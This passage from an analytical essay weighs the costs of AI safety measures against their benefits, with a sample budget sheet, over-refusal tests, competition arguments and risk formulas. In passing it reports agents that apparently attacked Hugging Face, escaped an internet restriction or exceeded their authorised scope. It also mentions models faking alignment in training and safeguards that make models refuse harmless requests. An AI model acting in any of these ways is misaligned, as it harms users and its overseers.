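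The limits in developers' safety frameworks mostly don't concern the cost of protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 frameworks and lists, among other shared features, thresholds of dangerous capability above which a model needs new safeguards. The framework from xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, also promised numerical thresholds. A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes two of them, both minimum standards of conduct. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A newer framework from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026, so these two thresholds may no longer apply.

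### A sample budget sheet

The budget sheet below is for an invented commercial assistant. Its limits are placeholders, since the right numbers depend on the product and its risks, but each line includes the information needed to enforce its limit. "Same" means the same baseline as the line above.

| Line | Baseline | Limit | Test | Action on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | None, since the level is absolute | Harmful answers to fewer than 2% of attacks | 1,000 unseen attacks, at most 12 failures | Do not release; strengthen training or filters |
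| Training | Same pipeline without safety data | 3% more GPU-hours, including failed runs | Job records, split by kind of prompt | Cut tuning runs before safety data |
| Latency | Helpful-only model without filters, on the same chips | 0.1 s more to first token, 5% more in total | Replay 10,000 logged requests on both systems | Screen with a probe; shorten safety reasoning |
| Price per completed task | Same | 5% more, with one-time costs spread over forecast use | Same replay, counting retries and fallback models | Reduce the largest item first |
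| Over-refusal | Same | Fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests newly refused | 20,000 conversations, at most 12 new refusals | Add harmless lookalike prompts; retune the filter |
| Mathematics and coding | Helpful-only model, equally tuned | Loss below 1 point | 10,800 questions | Lower the learning rate or protect general skills by projection |
| Instruction following | Same | Loss below 2 points | 2,700 prompts | Mix in general instruction data |
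| Harmless biology and chemistry | Same | Loss below 3 points | 1,200 questions | Check for refusals, then revise the safety data |
| Multi-step agent tasks | Same | Loss below 5 points | 870 tasks | Replace some refusals with limits on the agent's permissions |

The limits for safety and over-refusal each correspond to 20 cases in their samples, but the tests allow at most 12 because the one-sided 95% upper bound is just under 20 for 12 observed cases and above 20 for 13. A system whose true rate is half the limit would pass about 79% of the time. A developer who wants to pass more reliably needs a larger sample or a better system.

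The capability lines use non-inferiority tests with paired answers. The sample sizes assume that 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, or 20% for agent tasks, and give each test 95% power. If the tests were independent, a model that had lost no capability would pass all four about 81% of the time.

After a failed test, the developer should retest the repaired model on fresh questions, but repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A model whose true loss is exactly at the limit passes one test 5% of the time and at least one of three independent tests 14% of the time.

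The over-refusal line includes both refusals by the model and blocks by the filter, because the user gets no answer either way. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses the same rule. One safeguard in that study was a prompt that encouraged the model to refuse. It stopped none of the harmful attacks, but the model refused 39 of 100 harmless prompts with it, compared with 8 without it. A developer who counted only the filter's blocks would have recorded no over-refusals from this safeguard. Separate counts are still useful for finding which part to repair.

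The budget has a separate line for agent tasks because one refusal can end a long piece of work. If an agent needs 20 steps to plan a trip and wrongly refuses 1% of steps, it will fail to finish about 18% of trips. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training makes multi-step agents collapse before any threat appears and still leaves them open to attack. It proposes limiting what an agent is permitted to do, with checks outside the model. This is a position paper, and the budget doesn't depend on its claim that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. There is reason to test agents separately even if that claim is wrong, because a chat benchmark would not show these failures.

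### How an average hides a loss

An average over domains can hide a loss in one of them, as pooling benchmark questions can. If safety training lowers a model's score by 8 points in chemistry and doesn't change its scores in mathematics, coding and translation, the average loss is 2 points. That would satisfy a 2-point limit, even though the model would be a much worse assistant for a chemistry teacher.

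Averages over traffic have the same weakness. If one request in 200 concerns chemistry and the refusal rate on those requests rises by 20 points, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 points. Sharma and colleagues found a milder case, in which the classifiers that added 0.38 points overall raised false alarms more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

Even tests of general ability can give very different estimates of the damage from training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science, instruction following and mathematics. Fine-tuning the model to stop flattering its users lowered its scores by 15 to 35 points, depending on the test, so an estimate based on a single benchmark could have been wrong by 20 points. The paper's own method kept every score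 within about 7 points of the original.

One remedy is to limit the largest loss instead of the average. *Safin-1* (2026) reports its results for a 4-billion-parameter model this way, with no loss greater than 2.60 points on any of four capability benchmarks. This limit is more useful than an average loss of 2.60 points because it also covers the skill that declined most.

Separate limits need larger tests, though. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) compared versions of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, on MMLU. The models did not differ significantly across all 14,041 questions, but the individual topics had too few questions to tell them apart. The 57 topics average about 246 questions each. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, a loss of 3.3 points on a topic of that size is plausible even when the two scores are identical. A developer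 should therefore group topics into a few domains that matter to users and write enough questions for each, instead of setting 57 limits that it cannot check.

### Why the safety floor comes first

A helpful-only model meets every cost limit in the budget because it is the baseline. It needs no safety training, adds no delay, refuses no additional requests and loses no capability. Without a safety floor, the easiest way to stay within the budget is to skip safety training. A milder version of the problem arises when a developer weakens the safety training a little after each failed cost test, until the model passes.

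With a safety floor, the developer discards every version that is not safe enough and compares costs only among the rest. A weighted score that combines safety and cost lacks this protection, because a large enough saving can make up for any amount of harm. The floor also has to be demanding. The dishonesty limit quoted from xAI's 2025 framework would have allowed a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on the test, and the LessWrong post calls such thresholds nearly meaningless.

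The developer should also decide in advance what to do if no version meets both the floor and the cost limits. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, has such a rule. A version qualifies if the robot's completion rate is at most 10% on the task it should stop doing and its success rate on other tasks falls by at most 10 points. Among the qualifying versions, the researchers choose the one with the highest success rate on other tasks. If none qualifies, they drop the limit on lost success and choose among the versions that meet the 10% completion limit. If none meets that limit either, they choose the one that completes the unwanted task least often.

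That last step makes sense in an experiment, where researchers need a result to report, but a developer should not release a version of a commercial assistant that fails the safety floor. If some versions meet the floor but all exceed a cost limit, the developer can accept the higher cost, withdraw the model from the uses that push it over the limit, or delay the release and look for a method with a lower cost. The sheet should name who makes that choice, preferably someone outside the team whose deadline depends on it.

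## How large the budget should be

The limits in the sample budget sheet are placeholders, and choosing real ones requires a reason to accept one cost and reject another. Competition between developers is a reason to keep every limit near zero. If the benefits of RLHF offset its costs, safety may not need a budget at all. Some proposals would let the limit rise with the harm a safety method prevents, or reserve a fixed share of money or compute for safety in advance.

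### Competition and limits near zero

Suppose two companies sell equally capable assistants, and one adopts a safety method that makes its answers 10% more expensive. If that difference is enough to make customers switch, and no rule imposes the same cost on the other company, the safer company has to drop the method or lose its market. Either way, the method protects few people. On these premises, developers should adopt only methods that cost almost nothing.

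In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that even a 10% performance tax "might be prohibitive" in a competitive market, because companies that build on a language model can easily switch to another supplier's. He notes that the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney became more widely used than OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which had more safeguards, though they also differed in other ways. Even a company without competitors would have reason to avoid methods that weaken or delay its model, since both reduce revenue.

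Paul Christiano set a stricter standard in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He would call an alignment method a success if its costs grow more slowly than the AI systems, so that the costs' share of the total falls toward zero. For example, safety might take 10 of the 100 units of compute that a small system uses and 100 of the 10,000 that a larger one uses, which reduces safety's share from 10% to 1%.

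One of his reasons is that researchers can easily tell whether a method is competitive but not how far an uncompetitive one falls short, so they tend to be too optimistic about tolerating the shortfall. His other reason is that a developer can't safely be the only one using an uncompetitive method, because by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe.

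The premise easiest to challenge is that no rule makes competitors bear the same cost, since a law could hold every developer to the same minimum safety standard. Christiano replies that such rules are hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, because a country that holds back its AI industry may fall behind a less careful one. But he also expects society to accept some efficiency cost, and argues that agreement is easier when the cost is lower. This is a good reason to look for methods with lower costs, but it doesn't show that developers should go without protection when no low-cost method exists.

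Many of the costs are also too small for this argument to matter much. Anthropic's probe-based filter adds roughly 1% to the compute of running a large model, whereas Leike thought a tax of 10% might be prohibitive. Customers are more likely to notice a loss of several points in a skill they use every day, such as following precise instructions.

### The precedent from computer security

Many security defenses slow computers down, so their history is evidence of whether people will use protection that reduces performance. *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016), which compares defenses against attackers who try to redirect a running program, cites a 2013 survey by Szekeres and colleagues. They found that defenses with more than 10% overhead are rarely widely used and that practitioners want overhead below 5%.

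The survey supports the general idea better than it supports the numbers. For the 5%, Szekeres and colleagues cite only what "some believe" and the rules of a Microsoft prize contest. For the 10%, they compared defenses that were widely used with defenses that weren't. The widely used ones slowed programs by about 0% on average, and the lowest average slowdown among the rest was 5%. No defense fell between those figures, so the data fit a threshold of 1% as well as one of 4%, and give no particular support for 10%.

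Overhead wasn't the only barrier to adoption. Szekeres and colleagues blamed incompatibility with existing software for the failure of two defenses to gain wide adoption, though their overhead averaged 10% and 16%. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) likewise argues that the engineering effort of adding a defense often decides whether developers adopt it, although runtime overhead remains the main obstacle for software-only defenses. Preference-based safety training fits into developers' existing pipelines, so they may tolerate more overhead from it than from a method that would require a new pipeline.

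The response to Meltdown and Spectre is a counterexample to any fixed threshold. These processor flaws, made public in January 2018, could let one program read another's data. Google (2018) installed the main Linux fix for Meltdown on all the Linux servers that run its products. Gregg (2018), a Netflix engineer who tested the Meltdown fixes before Netflix deployed them, wrote that they caused the largest slowdowns he had ever seen in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

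Later measurements put the slowdown well above 10% on some tests. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) found that fixes for this family of flaws slowed an operating-system benchmark by over 30% on older processors, and JavaScript in the Firefox browser by about 20%. Phoronix's *The Current Spectre / Meltdown Mitigation Overhead Benchmarks On Linux 5.0* found that the default fixes slowed two Intel systems by about 13% and 17% on average over 57 benchmarks.

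However, benchmarks that stress the affected part of a system exaggerate the slowdown in ordinary use. According to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018), Gregg expected Netflix's systems to slow by only 0.1% to 6%. Most suppliers faced the same problem at the same time, so few could gain an advantage by omitting the fixes. The episode therefore fits Christiano's view that people will accept the drawbacks of protection when their competitors have to accept them too.

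Operators would still accept only so much overhead. A talk proposal, *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), described the overhead of complete protection as unacceptable in realistic use, because it would require clearing several of the processor's buffers very often and stopping neighboring cores. Operators settled for partial protection, and some of its overhead later fell. Behrens found that on newer processors the overhead on the operating-system benchmark was below 3%, although the overhead on JavaScript had hardly changed.

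The same defense can also slow programs far more in one implementation than in another. Memory tagging, a feature of Arm processors, gives each small piece of memory one of 16 labels and signals an error when a program uses the wrong label. It catches a typical memory error 15 times out of 16. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, ran the same programs on different chips with tagging in its strictest mode. The average slowdown was 56% on the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone and 10% on AmpereOne, a server chip. On the Pixel core, one program took 6.64 times as long with tagging as without it.

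The researchers traced the worst slowdowns to specific design decisions, and Ampere told them it had fixed one of the causes in its next chip. A strict limit applied to the Pixel's numbers would have ruled out memory tagging just before its slowdown became acceptable. Safety training methods can differ just as much, as W-DOOR and null-space projection did. A developer whose first method goes over budget should therefore try to improve or replace it before giving up on the protection.

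### Weeks of delay in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning in 2026, although the competition argument also implies that developers will not stop work while their competitors carry on. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused reinforcement learning for deployment on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments.

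OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards, so as of early October the pause had no fixed length. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

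A two-week pause adds about 15% to the three months that Leike once gave for aligning a pretrained model, so these companies accepted a delay larger than 10%. But they paused after security incidents, and they were trying to contain agents, not to teach a chatbot to refuse requests. The pauses are good evidence that developers will accept weeks of delay once a danger is visible, but weaker evidence of what they would give up to prevent a harm that hasn't yet happened.

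### Does RLHF pay for itself?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* rejects the assumption that developers must give something up for safety. It argues that RLHF makes models less toxic and much more useful, so even companies with little interest in safety have to use it to compete. If the training that makes a model safer also makes it a better product, developers need no separate budget for safety.

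The weak step in this argument is counting helpfulness and harmlessness training together. Suppose helpfulness training adds $10 million to a model's value and harmlessness training removes $1 million. RLHF as a whole then adds $9 million, but a company interested only in profit could skip the harmlessness training and keep the full $10 million. A commenter on the post makes this objection, and expects that training a model only to be helpful would not reduce its capability and might improve it.

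According to the reply under the post, some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability, and RLHF changes far more than whether a model uses rude words. This is true of RLHF as a whole, but the evidence for large gains mostly comes from comparisons with raw models. The post's other main example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that did much better than its predecessor on a test of resistance to attack. Reasoning training doesn't always improve safety, though. s1.1 became much better at mathematics but also gave harmful answers far more often.

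Some harmlessness training probably pays for itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that companies want to stop their models from insulting people whether or not they worry about catastrophes. An insulted customer may leave, so the company bears part of the harm. But if the model helps someone rob a bank, most of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. The argument that safety training pays for itself is therefore stronger for harms to customers than for harms to other people.

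Safety training can also have an opportunity cost, even if it pays for itself. If a developer spends $1 million on safety training that adds $1.5 million to a model's value, but could have added $3 million by spending the money on coding, the opportunity cost is $1.5 million. Another commenter makes this point without the numbers. The reply in the post is that some alignment techniques may turn out to be the most cost-effective way to improve a capability. That is possible, but it has to be shown for each technique.

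### Cheap methods that fail together

A safety method that costs nothing may still add little protection beyond what existing methods provide. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques by asking which of seven conditions might make each one fail. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, were among the easiest to adopt, and they shared almost all of their failure conditions. For example, all three might fail if a model only pretended to be aligned during training, or if checking an answer were about as hard as producing it.

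Dung and Mai illustrate why this matters with ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, ten layers fail as often as one, 10% of the time. Even if only 1% of cases defeat every layer at once, the overall failure rate is about 1%, a hundred million times the rate for independent layers.

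In Dung and Mai's comparison, the methods with the fewest shared weaknesses involved a large loss of capability. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. They expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They suggest public funding for such methods because private companies are unlikely to accept the loss. Their comparison relies on argument rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. It still gives a reason not to reject every method that greatly reduces capability, since a developer who did so might end up with several safeguards that all fail in the same situations.

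### Paying in proportion to the harm prevented

The risk-based argument is that a developer should accept a cost C if it is smaller than the expected harm it prevents:

C < Δp · L

Δp is the fall in the probability of the harm, and L is the loss if the harm happens. The rule assumes that someone can estimate both, that costs and harms can be measured in the same unit, such as dollars, and that the person deciding counts the whole loss.

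Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million over a model's lifetime and makes a disaster with a loss of $10 billion less likely. The table shows the expected benefit for different estimates of the original risk and of how much of it the safeguard removes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chance of the disaster without the safeguard | Safeguard removes a tenth of the risk | Safeguard removes half of the risk |
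|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $500 million |

The same safeguard is not worth its cost in the first row but is well worth it in the last. If it halves the risk, it breaks even when the original risk is 0.2%.

A developer who is unsure of the chance should use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% probability that the chance is 0.01% and a 20% probability that it is 1%. The average is 0.21%, and the expected benefit is $10.4 million, so she should buy the safeguard. If she lowers the 20% to 15%, the expected benefit falls to $7.9 million and she should not buy it. Using only the most likely value, 0.01%, would give a benefit of $0.5 million, because it ignores the 1% possibility that accounts for almost all of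 the expected benefit.

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten, so a developer can choose a number that gives the answer it wants. Publishing the break-even probability would partly address this by letting outsiders judge whether the true risk could plausibly be higher. Debating whether a risk exceeds 0.2% is easier than agreeing on its exact size. The developer should also estimate Δp with its other safeguards in place, because a method that halves the risk on its own may reduce it very little if a filter already stops the same attacks.

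The formula assumes that the decision-maker counts the whole loss, which is often untrue. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage its model does. At a 1% chance of disaster, halving the risk is worth $50 million to society but at most $5 million to the company, so the company would refuse to pay $10 million for it. Liability insurance or regulation could reduce the gap. Without them, a developer that applies the formula to its own losses will set its budget too low.

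C must also include harm that the safety method causes. If a model refuses to tell a parent whether two medicines are safe together, the harm may be much greater than the price of a second request. A risk-based limit can therefore be strict, even for a developer that cares a great deal about safety.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses a more cautious version of this comparison. An employer must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English court explained that the employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. One can write this as

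C ≤ k · Δp · L

where k is greater than 1. With k = 3, the $10 million safeguard is required whenever its expected benefit is at least $3.3 million. If it removes half of the risk, the break-even chance falls from 0.2% to about 0.07%, so the developer would have to buy it at a chance of 0.1% too.

The factor k puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave out the precaution. That suits a developer who is unsure of the risk and doesn't bear all of the loss. Regulators also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them, and the safety floor in the sample budget works the same way.

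The rule is easier to apply to a coal mine than to a new model, because mines have long accident records. It also doesn't specify how large k should be, and a large k combined with a speculative disaster could justify almost any expense. For AI, the rule is more useful for deciding who has to justify omitting a safety measure than for calculating a precise budget.

### A fixed share of spending

If nobody can estimate the benefit of safety work reliably, a developer could decide in advance how much to spend on it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. With a fixed share, safety funding doesn't depend on the outcome of each dispute with a product team, and the amount grows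 as the company does.

OpenAI had made a similar promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Quartz reported that the company said it was dedicating 20% of its computing power to the effort over four years. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said that its compute never came close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

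A later estimate of the team's share of OpenAI's compute is lower still, at 1–2%. It comes from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. The figure is second-hand, and it might be a percentage of a different total than the pledge was. Tech Brew wrote in its account of the investigation that OpenAI has since closed most of its safety teams.

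The wording of the pledge made it hard to check. OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had already secured, so the amount would not grow with the company. If a company's capacity triples every year, 20% of today's capacity is 6.7% of next year's and 0.7% of its capacity in three years. OpenAI also later described the promise as one to AI safety in general, not to a single team. Other safety work could then count toward the 20%, and outsiders would need accounts for the whole company to check whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

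A pledge measures only the resources put into safety, so a developer could keep it fully without training a safer model, simply by counting more of its shared training runs as safety work. Resources that really are used for safety can also fail to improve it, as happened when Tülu 3 became less safe during DPO.

A fixed share can also penalize companies for becoming more efficient. If a company with a compute quota reduced the compute its filter needs, as Anthropic did with its probe, it would have to find another use for the saved compute or appear to care less about safety.

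Research on future problems has no test score yet, so spending may be all that anyone can promise. That is a good reason to fund long-term safety research by a fixed share, with published definitions of what counts. But a fixed share is a poor way to decide how many points of capability a particular model may lose, because developers can test a finished model's safety directly.

### When a tenfold tax might be acceptable

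Leike exempts AI systems that do alignment research from his warning about competition. These systems don't compete for customers, and everyone benefits from sharing the results. It is acceptable for the safe version of such a system to need far more compute than an unsafe one, as long as the total is affordable.

Suppose the alignment work on a new model would cost 1% of the model's development cost without any tax. A 1,000% tax would add another 10% of the development cost, for a total of 11%. That is a lot of money, but a developer could pay it. Leike concludes that a 10-fold or even a 100-fold tax might be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

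The 100-fold case needs a lower starting cost. With the same 1%, a 10,000% tax would bring the alignment work to 101% of the development cost. If the work started at 0.1%, the total would be 10.1%. Leike also warns that taxes may compound if each generation of models faces a much higher tax. A tenfold rise in the tax from one generation to the next would take the total from 11% to 101%.

He considers a second possibility, that researchers need to find a lasting solution to alignment only once. In that case the tax hardly matters as long as the total cost stays below what humanity can raise in time. For example, if the work would cost $100 million without a tax and $1.1 billion with one, and funders could provide $5 billion, the tax would waste money but wouldn't prevent success.

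A developer may be able to handle a tenfold increase in compute by using more chips, but research that takes ten times as long may come too late. Leike therefore wants to keep delays and development costs low even where a large performance tax is acceptable. If alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he expects would be very hard to coordinate.

### Everyday assistants and models with dangerous abilities

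The arguments lead to different limits for an ordinary assistant and for a model that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack.

| Argument | Everyday assistant | Model with dangerous biological or cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Keep added price, delay and lost capability to a few percent | Seek rules that bind competitors, since one company may be unable to bear a large cost alone |
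| Self-financing | Needs no budget for harms that drive customers away | Covers little, because most victims would not be customers |
| Harm prevented | Set a strict limit, because modest harms can't justify a broad loss | Accept a large loss, or do not release the model |
| Fixed share | Adds little, since safety is testable | Fund research on safeguards before the ability appears |

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how far apart the limits can be. An everyday assistant answers 1 billion requests over its lifetime. Further safety training would prevent 20,000 harmful answers that each do $50 of harm, a benefit of $1 million. It would also cause 100,000 wrongful refusals that cost users $1 each, and every point of capability lost would spoil 10 million answers worth 5 cents each. A one-point loss brings the total cost to $600,000, so the training is worthwhile. A two-point loss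 brings it to $1.1 million, which exceeds the benefit. The cost equals the benefit at a loss of 1.8 points, so the risk-based limit here is about as strict as a limit based on competition.

Suppose the model could also help with an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, and the training makes such an attack 0.1 percentage points less likely. The expected benefit rises by $10 million, and the limit rises to almost 22 points.

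A developer would rarely need to give up that much general ability, because the danger is concentrated in a few subjects. If one request in 200 concerned biology, blocking all of them would lose 5 million answers. If each answer were worth 5 cents, the loss would be $250,000, less than the cost of losing one point across all subjects. But answers to biologists may be worth much more than the average. At $2 each, the loss would be $10 million, and the developer would have good reason to exempt verified laboratories from the block.

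Anthropic accepted a concentrated cost of this kind with Claude Fable 5, whose filters blocked many science questions but hardly affected general work.

A developer who sets a larger budget for a model with dangerous abilities doesn't have to spend it on more refusal training, which did far less than classifiers against the attacks that Sharma and colleagues replayed. The next million dollars would probably do more good if spent on filters, access controls or another safeguard that fails in different situations from refusal training.
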